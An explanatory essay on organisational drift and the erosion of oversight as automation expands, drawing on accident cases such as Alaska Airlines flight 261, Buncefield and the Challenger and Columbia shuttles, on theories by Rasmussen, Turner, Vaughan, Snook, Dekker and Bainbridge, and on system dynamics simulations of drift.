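# Organisational drift in high-consequence industries: why oversight erodes as automation expands

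## What organisational drift is and how it could be linked to automation

Organisational drift is a gradual, mostly unnoticed movement of an organisation's practice towards the limits of safe operation. The idea comes from the study of accidents in aviation, spaceflight, shipping, nuclear power and chemical processing, where one failure can kill many people, so several groups check the work. Accidents still happen, and investigators often find no mistake large enough to explain them. The human-factors researcher Sidney Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, attributes drift to scarcity and competition, which push many small daily decisions in the same direction. Drift could become more likely, or harder to notice, as machines take over more of the work.

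Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California in 2000. A long screw running through a nut moved the aircraft's tailplane up and down, and the nut's thread had worn away for lack of grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the airline began scheduling the task every eight months, with no limit on flight hours, which came to about 2,550 hours at Alaska's rate of flying. Each extension had its reasons, and the aircraft kept flying after each one. The last extension was the largest after 1985, and perhaps the hardest to notice because the unit had changed from hours to months.

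### Error, violation and gamble

Drift develops over years and changes the consequences of a momentary error, such as a mechanic forgetting a bolt or a pilot misreading a dial. The screw from flight 261 showed no sign of adequate greasing when it was last due. Under the original schedule, one missed greasing would have left the nut without fresh grease for about 600 or 700 hours. Under the 1996 schedule, the same lapse left it without fresh grease for more than 5,000 hours. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) concluded that the final error explains little in such cases. Once many people have used up the margin for error, ordinary variation in one person's behaviour can trigger the accident, and if that person had done better, something else would probably have triggered it later.

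A deliberate violation requires someone who knows a rule and chooses to break it. Alaska Airlines also extended the interval between its checks for wear in the nut from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. The regulator had agreed to the change, and according to Dekker it broke no rule.

Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike simply by working to rule. Scott Snook, a former military officer who became an organisational theorist, called the slow separation of local practice from written procedure practical drift. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, adopts the term in its *Safety Management Manual* and repeats Snook's view that no system escapes it, however carefully designed. Some staff in such a system are, strictly speaking, breaking rules, but Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues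 (2023) note in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that people who depart from a safety norm often seem unaware of it or feel justified. Nobody plans the outcome either, and the course page *Rasmussen and practical drift* distinguishes drift from the tactic of splitting a large intended change into steps too small for opponents to notice.

In a calculated gamble, someone estimates a danger, weighs it against a gain and accepts it. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, describe the risk that builds up before accidents as "essentially unrecognised", which means that nobody has assessed the total and so nobody can accept it. The space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, is hard to classify as either a gamble or drift. NASA's managers knew that hot gas was eroding seals in the booster rockets and accepted the risk launch after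 launch, which resembles a gamble. But they had started to drift, because they judged the risk tolerable from the shuttles' safe returns rather than from the condition of the seals, even as the damage became more frequent and more severe.

### The people who oversee a hazardous operation

Oversight means checking by people who can stop or correct the work. Rasmussen arranged these people in layers above the hazardous process. The operators are closest to it, watching the instruments and handling the controls. (In nuclear power, "operator" often means the company that runs the plant, but here it means the person.) Supervisors plan and check the operators' work. Company management decides on staffing, budgets and maintenance. A regulator, acting under laws the government has passed, sets rules for the company and can enforce them.

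Instructions pass down through these layers, and information passes up in logs, incident reports and reviews. Rasmussen treated the whole arrangement as a control system, which can perform no better than its measurements. In the case of Flight 261, for example, nobody required technicians to record the wear they measured on this type of aircraft, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in the figures. A manager or inspector who wanted to see the trend would have had no records to check.

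The layers also change at different speeds, with technology the fastest, management slower and law the slowest. Rasmussen estimated that regulators need six to ten years to write detailed rules. A company can therefore install a new kind of machine long before any outsider has worked out how to inspect it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats the industry, the regulator and other stakeholders as three institutional layers of protection in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*. Companies have the main responsibility for safety, the regulator is responsible for overseeing it, and the IAEA expects other stakeholders to help make sure that both do their jobs.

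### Safety margin and defence in depth

Tank 912, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, helps explain both organisational drift and automation. The tank, which held 6 million litres, overflowed on 11 December 2005, and the vapour exploded. The *Buncefield* report by the Competent Authority, the two British agencies that jointly regulate such sites, describes the safeguards meant to contain the petrol.

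The safety margin is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which they lose control of it. For the tank, that is the gap between the level at which staff stop filling and the level at which petrol comes out of the roof vents. The time this gap gives staff to react matters more than its volume. If they leave 100 cubic metres free, they have eleven minutes at a flow of 550 cubic metres an hour, but under seven at 900. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding the tank rose from 550 to 900 without the depot supervisors' knowledge, so the margin shrank although nobody at the depot had changed anything.

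Defence in depth means using several protective layers so that no single failure causes an accident. At Tank 912, an automatic gauge showed the level on a screen and triggered three alarms at successive heights. A separate switch, set higher than the alarms, was meant to close the valves automatically. A retaining wall, called a bund, surrounded the tank, with drains and catchment areas beyond it.

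Nuclear engineers have the most developed version of the idea. INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the expert group that advises the head of the IAEA, sets out five levels:

- sound design and operation, to prevent faults;
- control and detection of the faults that occur anyway;
- engineered safety systems, to contain accidents that the designers foresaw;
- management of severe accidents beyond those;
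- emergency response outside the site.

The levels of protection have to be independent, so that a failure at one does not disable the next. At Buncefield, all three alarms took their reading from the gauge, so when it stuck at 3.05 in the morning, none of them could sound. The switch was independent of the gauge, but it did not work either. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the right position, and neither the firm that installed it nor the site's staff knew that. Petrol began to spill at 5.37. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the bunds leaked.

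INSAG states explicitly that having several layers of defence does not justify running a plant while one is missing. The depot had done this the year before, when it kept Tank 912 in use from early April until July 2004 with a high-level switch known to be out of order, and nothing happened. Rasmussen had argued that when defences overlap, breaching one has no visible effect as long as the others hold, so the people responsible get no signal. He expected such defences to decay steadily under pressure to save money.

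### The three-part pattern

The suspected link with automation has three parts. Organisations give machines more work and more freedom in doing it, people check less, and people come to understand the system less. Writers on AI have recently applied this description to companies that hand work to AI systems. The account is persuasive, so a case that shows only one or two of the parts is easily described as if it showed all three. It helps to treat the parts as separate claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.

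One claim is that a higher degree of automation (the share of a task, from gathering information to acting, that the machine performs) leads people to check less. Some reduction may be sensible, because a reliable machine needs less watching than an unreliable one. The concern is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

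The claim about understanding is that people who hand over a task to an automated system gradually lose their knowledge of how the system works and how to take over from it. Staff's lack of this knowledge on the day of an accident does not show that they lost it, because they may never have had it.

The third claim is that less checking and less understanding together raise the risk of a serious accident. It could be false even if the other two are true.

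Buncefield only partly fits the pattern of oversight eroding as automation expands. Supervisors relied on the alarms to control the filling of tanks, and nobody on site understood the switch. The Competent Authority pointed to a fourfold rise in throughput since the late 1960s, twelve-hour shifts, poor handovers and a single screen that could fully display only one tank at a time. It did not trace either problem to a growth in automation. Nobody on site had ever known what the switch's padlock was for, so that understanding could not have eroded. The supervisors were also hardly complacent about the gauge, as one had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable.

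Flight 261 involved no shift of work to machines. Mechanics greased the screw by hand throughout, at longer and longer intervals. Cost pressure was enough to produce drift, which complicates the two claims about people even where automation is present. A company short of money may buy machines and also cut the staff who check them. Checking then declines as automation grows, but automation does not cause the decline.

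Automation can also make an operation safer while making the people who supervise it worse at their job. INSAG counts automation among the refinements of defence in depth, and reactors rely on automatic systems, together with prepared staff actions, to control power, cool the fuel and confine radioactive material. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manual process goes wrong once in 100 operations and staff miss one fault in ten, which gives one accident in 1,000 operations. Automation cuts the faults to one in 1,000 operations, but the staff, now out of practice, miss half of them. Accidents fall to one in 2,000 operations, although staff are five times as likely to miss a fault. In this arithmetic, automation increases accidents only if it raises the chance of a miss by a larger factor than it reduces faults.

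The sum leaves out how much time people have once something goes wrong. Rasmussen warned that people adapt to a safety improvement and use up the safety margin it adds, citing radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars. If the new design also makes loss of control more abrupt, the system can end up less safe than before.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the writing on drift is theoretical. It can describe a mechanism and help researchers decide what to look for, but it cannot show how often the mechanism operates. Sedlar and colleagues found 33 papers that met their criteria, but did not apply the usual tools for grading the quality of evidence because the literature was mostly conceptual. A simulation can go further by showing that certain assumptions are sufficient to produce drift, but it cannot show whether real organisations meet those assumptions.

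Accident reports contain more detail than any other source. The investigation behind the Buncefield report took over four years, and much of its evidence went before a criminal court. But accident reports suffer from selection bias, because investigators start from a disaster and work backwards. Rasmussen remarked that after an accident it is always easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following established practice, and Dekker has argued that departures from procedure precede safe outcomes as often as they precede accidents. A report can therefore show that an organisation drifted and how, but not how many others drifted just as far without harm.

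Fieldwork avoids part of this problem, since the observer watches ordinary work before anyone knows how it will end. It covers few organisations, though, and a serious accident is unlikely while the observer is there. Experiments are the best test of the claims about checking and understanding. A researcher can assign people at random to more or less automation, which rules out cost pressure as the hidden cause, and then plant a fault to see who catches it. However, the sessions usually last hours or days, which is too short to observe drift that takes years.

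Only operating records kept across many sites and years can directly test the claim about accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that analysts often have to count lesser incidents instead, but drift makes those counts less reliable. Dekker points out that before 1985, Alaska Airlines staff could have reported a failure to check the nut for wear every 2,500 hours as an incident. By 1996 the approved schedule no longer required checks that often, so staff had no reason to report the same omission.

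## Theories of why safety margins shrink

### Turner's incubation period

Until the late 1970s, engineers did nearly all the research into why technological disasters happen. The British sociologist Barry Turner then read the public inquiries into three major disasters and asked what the organisations had been doing in the years before. He published his answer in 1976 and expanded it into a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts that Turner found people had invariably overlooked warnings that could have averted the disaster. He called such disasters failures of foresight and tried to explain why nobody had acted on the warnings.

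Turner divided the history of a disaster into six stages, described in the retrospective article *Barry Turner*. In the first, people share certain beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. In the second, the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, the disaster begins, and rescue and salvage follow. In the last stage, usually after an inquiry, people revise their beliefs and precautions. Turner counted an event as part of the incubation only if nobody had understood it at the time. If the sole cause was a bad response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to speak of an accident than a disaster.

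Turner gave several reasons why people fail to notice a growing danger. They may hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or focus on a conspicuous problem, which he called a decoy, and miss a worse one. Information gets lost in complicated situations, and visitors or trespassers on a site do things nobody planned for. Regulations fall out of date or staff do not know them, so breaches look like ordinary practice. People are also reluctant to fear the worst and play down a danger as it emerges. The padlock at Buncefield, whose purpose nobody on site knew, would count as lost information.

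Turner did not think that more diligent individuals would solve this. He argued that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster in a place believed to be secure, unless that person has a large organisation's resources and plenty of time. He also suggested that organisations coordinate partly by persuading their decision-makers to neglect the same things. If so, every organisation will have some blind spots. Powerful groups strongly influence what everyone neglects, because they can specify which hazards count.

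Downer objects that some disasters have no warning that anyone could have recognised. In 1988 an eighteen-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737, Aloha Airlines flight 243, at 24,000 feet. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, and they believed, with good reason but wrongly, that a tear would open a small flap and go no further. In a case like this the safety margin was always smaller than people thought, rather than shrinking over time. Any account of drift therefore has to show that the margin once existed. Flight 243 is only a partial example, since corrosion and fatigue had weakened the skin over years and the investigators also criticised the airline's maintenance.

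### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Turner's stages do not explain why the unnoticed changes should tend towards danger rather than cancel out. Rasmussen offered an explanation in his 1997 paper, with a model that has since become the standard picture of drift.

Objectives and rules never settle every detail of a job, so the people doing it have some choice in how they work. Three boundaries limit that choice. Work past the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organisation can afford. Work past the boundary of unacceptable workload demands more than staff will put up with. Work past the boundary of functionally acceptable performance can cause people to lose control of the process.

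Rasmussen described two steady pressures on working practice, which he called gradients. Managers push for cheaper ways of working, which moves practice away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways of working, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Together these pressures move practice towards the boundary of acceptable performance, which neither pushes against, even if nobody wants a more dangerous operation.

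People also keep adjusting how they work because conditions differ from day to day. Rasmussen compared these adjustments to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. The adjustments have no overall direction, but people learn from them which variants save money or effort, and they keep those. Suppose a crew has to walk to a pump and confirm the reading on the screen before each start. One busy night somebody skips the walk, the reading turns out to be right, and the pump starts ten minutes early. Others copy this, and eventually the planners assume the shorter time, so the walk now causes a delay as well as taking effort. Once practice has moved close to the boundary of safe operation, an ordinary variation is enough to cross it, and if people cannot reverse the crossing, the result may be an accident.

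Safety campaigns counter the pressure to reduce cost and effort by making people aware of a boundary short of the real one. The gap between the two is the margin for error. Rasmussen called this effect a counter gradient and thought campaigns would have to continue indefinitely, because the pressure is constant and they work only while they last. When a campaign stops, practice should start moving toward the real boundary again. He thought it more promising to make the real boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. People might even work closer to a known boundary more safely than they would with a generous margin that erodes unpredictably.

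Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, developed this into a feedback loop. An organisation should set an explicit safety target, measure its actual level of safety, and correct the difference without waiting for an accident. Measurement is the hardest step, and defence in depth makes it harder because, as Rasmussen had pointed out, breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The boundary of safe action for each person therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers.

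He illustrated this with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Separately, operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew docked by a different procedure and worked under time pressure. Each department was trying to save money in its own area, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had used. A decision that had been safe for years could become unsafe because another department changed something.

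Rasmussen said that court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl demonstrated a systematic migration of this kind and ruled out a coincidence of independent failures. All four are accident cases, so selection bias limits what they can show about organisations in general. His diagram also has no units, so it doesn't show how fast an organisation is moving or how much safety margin remains. An analyst can attribute improved safety to a strong counter gradient and reduced safety to a weak one. Testing the model therefore requires a measure of the pressures that does not depend on the outcome, and researchers who simulate it have to choose their own.

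### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen argues that people drift partly because they cannot see the boundary of safe operation. At NASA, engineers could examine the damage after each space shuttle flight, yet they still came to accept it. In 1996, after ten years studying how this happened, the sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision*, about the shuttle lost 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986.

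Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Sedlar and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, report that engineers had found erosion on the primary rings in 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. Most of those nine also showed signs of leaking gas, and some backup rings had eroded too. NASA had put the rings in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. That was a formal constraint on launching, but managers waived it each time, citing earlier successes. Thiokol, the booster contractor, even suggested treating the problem as closed.

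Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because no harm has followed. Engineers find some unexpected damage, study it and judge it tolerable. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, so they now expect damage of that size. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the new norm rather than the original design, which allowed for none. Engineers did try to fix the problem with the rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and NASA came to see the risk as acceptable because its repeated fixes seemed to work.

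The day before the launch, the forecast was about −1 °C. Some of the contractor's engineers feared that the rings would not seal in such cold, but too few tests had been done to show how the rings behaved below 12 °C. Managers told the engineers to provide evidence for their concern, although the people who want to launch usually have to show that it is safe. The lack of tests therefore counted in favour of launching, when it should have been a reason to wait.

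Vaughan also described a mechanism she called structural secrecy. When an organisation divides its work among departments and levels, it also divides its knowledge, so people can lack information they need even though nobody is hiding it. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume in NASA's history series, applies the term to poor communication between the layers of the agency's administration. A senior manager may hear that a risk is acceptable but not how uncertain the people who first judged it were.

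Vaughan told the magazine *Astronomy* that managers had not argued for a launch they knew to be risky and were as surprised as everyone else by the Challenger disaster. She concluded that the more familiar account, in which managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overruled the engineers, was wrong. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, attributes that account to the press and to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster. The difference matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter people who knowingly take risks but does little to deter those who believe they are following the rules.

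One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said that the launch involved "essentially the same risk" as every flight since the erosion first appeared. Either side could quote him, since he knew there was a risk but believed it had not grown, even on an exceptionally cold night. Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the years in which that belief formed, but less so for the evening before the launch, when engineers who knew the rings well objected outright. Critics argue that managers who put the crew first would have postponed the launch, whatever they had come to regard as normal.

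NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally classed this as an in-flight anomaly, but downgraded it to an "action item" only months before the disaster. Sedlar and colleagues also describe a study by Robin Dillon and others, which found that the number of anomalies reported per mission fell before each disaster. Dillon's group thought that people had stopped regarding some faults as anomalies. Successful repairs would also reduce the number, but NASA had repaired neither the rings nor the foam.

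Columbia is weaker confirmation of the theory than it first appears, because the investigators' agreement with Vaughan is not independent. She largely wrote the official report's chapter comparing the accident with Challenger. The history of foam loss, however, does not depend on her interpretation.

Before both disasters, NASA's engineers kept recording the damage, but people came to attach less importance to it. An organisation can therefore lose effective oversight without carrying out fewer inspections, and a researcher who only counts inspections would miss the change. Neither disaster shows people handing over their checks to a machine.

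### Snook, Dekker and the protective structure

Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from a 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. According to Ansell's *Disaster Incubation*, Snook first analysed the individual components that had broken down and decided that together they did not explain the shootdown. He then looked at how separate groups had developed their own routines. Each routine was efficient locally, and repeated success had confirmed it, but it conflicted with the wider rules that everybody else assumed.

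Snook adds the problem of coordination. Two groups' practices can diverge for years without harm, which gives each group good evidence that its own way of working is sound. The mismatch becomes dangerous only when one group depends on the other to follow the written procedure.

Dekker focuses more on how the steps accumulate. At Alaska Airlines, no single extension of the greasing interval after 1985 exceeded 60 per cent, but together they multiplied it by more than three and a half. People judged each extension against the previous interval, and hardly anyone had reason to compare it with the manufacturer's original figure.

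Scarcity explains why the steps went in one direction, and Dekker adds that organisations get much better feedback about money than about safety. An airline that extends a maintenance interval can immediately measure the hours and dollars saved, but it cannot measure how much safety it has given up. When the aircraft lands safely, the decision looks correct, and the new interval becomes the starting point for the next extension.

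His most distinctive claim is that the structure meant to protect the aircraft helped to cause the drift. The intervals grew under supervision. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators developed maintenance guidance together, through steering groups and review boards, and regulators often headed the committees. New guidance in 1970 and 1980, with later revisions, was supposed to adapt maintenance to experience in service. But nobody tracked the wear, so the experience consisted largely of the fact that aircraft had not crashed. The committees lengthened the intervals by doing their job with that evidence.

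Daily work on the aircraft seemed just as unremarkable to the mechanics. They often greased the screw at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through access panels barely wide enough for a hand. The mechanic who last did the job on the accident aircraft had taken to wearing a head lamp. In 1997, technicians measured the play between the screw and the nut at 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted limit, and the rules were unclear about what to do next. The airline had no replacement parts at that site. Six days and several shift changes later, another check gave a lower reading, and the aircraft went back into service. The airline had only one fixture for the measurement, which it had made itself, and readings routinely varied.

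The investigators concluded that where designers cannot eliminate a single catastrophic failure, a comprehensive programme of maintenance and inspection is necessary. Dekker is scathing about this official remedy, arguing that they had just spent 250 pages proving that it does not work. That goes too far, because one failed programme does not show that all of them fail. But it does show that adding a committee or an inspection is no guarantee against drift if it relies on the same poor evidence as before.

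### Where the authors disagree

These writers agree that ordinary people doing ordinary work can bring about a disaster, but they disagree about why. Rasmussen blamed competition, which forces companies to cut costs. Turner put more weight on beliefs and lost information. Vaughan also blamed competition in part, but thought it worked through NASA's structure and culture to change what people saw as a reasonable risk. Snook's explanation required only that local routines kept working.

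The Black Hawk case counts against the narrowest version of Rasmussen's claim, because military units do not compete for customers and their practice still drifted. Dekker avoids this problem by citing scarcity in general, which he says affects every organisation, including regulators. He is probably right, but a pressure common to all organisations cannot explain why one airline drifted further than another. To explain that, he would have to show that scarcity was worse at Alaska Airlines, or that something limited its effect elsewhere.

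Theorists also disagree about method. James Reason, a psychologist, compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. Dekker replied that this describes the holes accurately after an accident but doesn't explain how they formed. Ansell notes that in a later book Dekker called both Reason and Turner too "Newtonian", meaning that they still looked for the broken part. The charge seems unfair to Turner, since Vaughan, who knew his work well, thought his main achievement was discovering that disasters develop through a long process. If the cause lies in a web of relationships, as Dekker proposes, it is hard to find and harder to repair, and he concedes that looking for faults at least gives people something to fix.

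Others doubt that drift is the main problem. In his normal accident theory, Charles Perrow attributes some accidents to the way complex systems are built. Researchers on high-reliability organisations study how some hazardous operations avoid accidents for so long.

### Bainbridge and the operator's remaining tasks

None of these theories is about automation. The classic argument on that subject comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about individual operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, designers and regulators had called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes Bainbridge's paper as one of those that explained why this would make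 matters worse.

Her argument starts with the designer, who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose with human abilities in mind. The main ones are usually monitoring whether the automatic system works properly and, when it does not, taking over or calling someone who can.

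Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This timing deteriorates without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after a long period of monitoring. Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. They usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than normal work does.

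The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is harder still when a computer's decisions are too fast and complex for a person to follow. The operator can then judge only whether the result seems acceptable, even though the company installed the computer because it made better decisions than people.

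*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a text on Dekker's website, argues that people who lack the skill to run the process would also not know what to look for while monitoring it. Loss of practice then harms operators' monitoring as well as their ability to take over from automation.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. She based her claims about the limits of vigilance and the loss of unused skills on published research, but described the prospect that later generations of operators would lack the skills of former manual operators only as "some concern". She also cited evidence that automation can help. In one simulator study, pilots using an autopilot planned more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Laboratory researchers have since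 tested many of her claims.

Automated ferries in Norway show what the tasks left to human operators can look like. For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (2022), Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues interviewed five navigators on two ferries that can cross, and in one case dock, at the press of a few buttons. The navigators remained responsible for the ship and described themselves as a kind of backup. The team also interviewed nine designers and researchers, who saw the navigator as part of a control loop and mostly discounted the improvised skills that a sudden takeover needs. The sample is small, but Bainbridge had identified the same gap between how designers think of operators and the work operators do.

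### From the operator to the organisation

Several of Bainbridge's steps fit the organisational theories well. Rasmussen's two gradients favour automation, since a machine that costs less and saves staff effort satisfies managers and workers. Dekker's unequal feedback helps explain why managers might then neglect training. They can see the cost of a simulator day at once, but the skill lost by cancelling it may stay hidden until the next emergency.

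This account connects most closely with defence in depth, in which a trained operator is one layer of protection. When a machine is reliable, the operator seldom has to step in, so the decay of that layer stays hidden. Bainbridge added that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault by correcting for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can no longer compensate. The operator's skill and the plant's condition may then decline together without either showing on the screen.

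Time matters in both accounts. The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand before. Their successors have not, but the emergency procedures may still depend on that experience. The procedures would then be an example of what Turner meant by precautions that no longer match the situation. This mismatch can arise through retirement alone, without anyone breaking a rule or even making a decision.

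Drifting from written procedures could sometimes be safer than following them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. If this gave the operators useful practice, their departure from instructions preserved a layer of defence that closer supervision removed.

No author explains how automation's effect on operators would extend to managers and regulators. Bainbridge observed that a supervisor who never reviews the relevant knowledge cannot take over either, but she did not argue that successful automation leads managers to cut inspections or regulators to visit less often. The organisational theorists would expect people to cut back on any precaution that seems unnecessary, with or without automation, so their theories cannot separate the effect of automation from that of cost pressure.

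No one explains why the process should continue, either. The cycle would be complete only if poorly practised operators made more mistakes and managers responded by automating still more tasks. Bainbridge's designer, who wants to remove an unreliable operator, might well react that way. But when an operator takes over badly from the machine, an organisation could equally respond by providing more training or returning some tasks to people.

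The theories also don't specify how quickly operators lose skills or how often they need them. If an operator's skill lasts a year without practice and the operator has to intervene every month, those interventions maintain the skill. Bainbridge recognised this when she wrote that frequent alarms give operators experience of controlling the process. If the operator has to intervene only once in ten years, they will be out of practice at almost every failure. Making the machine more reliable therefore gives operators less practice, but also reduces how often the lost skill matters.

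## Simulation models and the arithmetic of quiet years

NASA's managers treated each safe return of the shuttle as evidence that its seals were good enough. Analysts can calculate how strong that evidence was, just as they can for a plant that has gone ten years without an accident.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and no flight affects another. The chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss is (1 − *p*)^24. To find out how dangerous the shuttle could have been and still produced that record, set the chance at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

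*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A shuttle that failed on 11.7 per cent of flights would still have had a one in twenty chance of completing all 24. Statisticians call that failure rate the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The record is strong evidence only against rates above it. The true rate may have been far lower, but the flights alone could not show that. Bringing the limit down to one failure in 1,000 would take 2,995 flights without a loss.

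The calculation also overstates the evidence from past flights because it assumes that they were alike. If the damage was getting worse, or the next launch was much colder than the earlier ones, past success was even weaker evidence. Engineers need tests and analysis to justify more confidence than the flight record supports.

The second calculation concerns defence in depth at a plant with three protective layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs protection, such as when a tank is about to overflow. If the layers fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands (100 × 100 × 100). At ten demands a year, that is one accident about every 100,000 years.

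If each layer decays until it fails once in ten demands, all three fail together once in 1,000 demands, or about once in 100 years. The risk has risen a thousandfold, but the chance of getting through ten years (100 demands) without an accident has fallen only from 99.99 per cent to about 90 per cent (0.999^100). Managers who count only accidents will probably see a clean record whether or not the layers have decayed, and they would need about 300 accident-free years to rule out the higher rate with 95 per cent confidence.

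Staff would learn much faster by examining the layers. If they checked all three after every demand, they would find about three failures a year in the decayed plant, compared with about one every three years in the original.

Multiplying the three rates is correct only if the failure of one layer does not make the others more likely to fail. A budget cut that weakens one layer makes accidents ten times as frequent, or about once in 10,000 years. But if the same technicians maintain all three layers, a cut in their hours may weaken every layer at once, which produces the thousandfold increase.

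The layers may also begin to fail together. Suppose that, on one demand in 1,000, the overworked technicians have left all three layers switched off after a test. Each layer still fails on only about 1.1 per cent of demands, so an inspector who looked at them one at a time would notice almost no change. But accidents would happen about once in 100 years, as often as with three badly decayed layers that fail independently.

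### Morrison and Wears on Rasmussen's boundaries

These calculations assume the decay, but several researchers have tried to generate it with system dynamics models, which are simulations built from feedback loops. The modeller chooses quantities that build up or drain away, such as trust or a backlog of work, and writes equations for how each affects the others from month to month. In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it, as a thermostat does. In a reinforcing loop, the effects amplify the change.

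In 2021, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram of the three boundaries into a simulation model. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's structure and extends it to shipping. Morrison and Wears placed an organisation's practice on a vertical line, where higher means safer. They merged the cost and workload boundaries into one efficiency boundary at the top and put the safety boundary at the bottom. Since nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is until an accident happens, people go by an accepted limit some way above it.

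Two balancing loops keep practice between the limits, because people push it back harder the closer it gets to either one. Two reinforcing loops move the limits. When practice falls below the accepted safety limit without an accident, people hurry to correct it, but they also conclude that the lower position was tolerable and lower the limit. Practice is now further from the limit, so the pressure to be careful weakens and practice sinks again. At the other end, managers come to expect the cheaper way of working, which lowers the efficiency limit and increases the downward pressure. A near miss therefore makes people more careful for a while but less careful afterwards. In the simulations, practice drifted towards the safety boundary much as Rasmussen had described.

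Nizar and colleagues modelled the organisation as managers ashore and a crew at sea. Pressure to save money adds to the crew's workload, and the crew take shortcuts that the managers do not hear about. The team ran two scenarios 100 times each. In one, managers allowed for only part of the crew's departure from planned practice, and in the other they knew its full extent. Over ten simulated years, the company averaged 8.56 accidents with poorly informed managers and 4.99 with well-informed managers, a reduction of about two-fifths.

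Over one year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, and the variation between runs was much larger than that gap. Someone with a single year's record could hardly have told the two companies apart. The model's quantities have no real-world units, so the accident counts are useful for comparing the scenarios but do not predict how often ships will have accidents.

### The confidence trap

In Morrison and Wears's model, an organisation relaxes its own limits. *Frontiers in Operations* (2024), an article in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, adds a regulator who also becomes less strict. In the "confidence trap", both the regulator and the company come to believe that the operation is safe because there have been no disasters for a long time.

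The model's documentation, *Supplement S1*, describes five loops. The first is ordinary learning, in which a new type of aircraft or plant fails often, engineers study the failures and improve the safety standards, and failures become rarer. The regulator then perceives less risk, trusts the company more and agrees to weaker precautions, such as delayed maintenance. Inside the company, people trade safety for productivity. The standards also stop changing, because frequent failures had prompted most of the revisions, and the standards go out of date as people add new components and find new uses for the equipment. In the last loop, a whistleblower goes public once the gap between actual and ideal safety passes a threshold.

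Engineers keep learning about common failures throughout, and the company gets better at handling everyday problems, but it becomes less able to stop a rare failure from turning into a disaster.

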